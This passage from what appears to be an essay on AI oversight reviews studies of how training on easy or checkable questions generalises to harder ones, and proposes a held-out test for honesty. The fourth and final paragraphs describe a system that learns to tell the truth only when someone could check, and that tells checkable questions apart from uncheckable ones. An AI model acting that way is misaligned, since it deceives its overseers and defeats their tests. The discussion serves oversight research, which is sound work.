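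In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mainly on questions of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training.

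*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on generalizing to harder problems. With nearly every method tested, training only on small problems improved performance on large ones. But training on one form of a procedure barely improved performance on another form, and sometimes worsened it, unless the training data followed a specially designed sequence.

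The results of Kordi and colleagues may be too pessimistic for an overseer's purposes. The researchers measured how difficult questions were for models, which had little to do with human measures of difficulty such as school grade. An overseer cares about questions that people can't check, and a model may find many of those easy. Earlier studies that used human ratings of difficulty found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones.

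Honesty raises a further problem because the system may know answers that the overseer can't check. The rules "say what is true" and "say what is true when somebody could check" give the same answers to every question the overseer can check, so both earn full reward. Checks alone can't determine which rule a system learns. That depends partly on which rule the pretrained model learns more easily, as it does with the methods that reward coherence. With frequent checks, the overseer doesn't have to rely on truth being a focal point for the questions it can check, but it still needs a very similar assumption for the rest.

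On political statements, the probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on comparisons of two numbers also followed political leaning more than accuracy. Combining the easy answers with a reward for consistency helped only sometimes.

An overseer can run the same kind of test on its own systems. It sets aside some questions that take great effort to check, trains the system only on easier ones, and then checks whether its answers to the questions it set aside are still honest. Dishonest answers would be a clear warning, but honest answers would be weaker evidence, because the system might still distinguish questions that are hard to check from questions that nobody can check.
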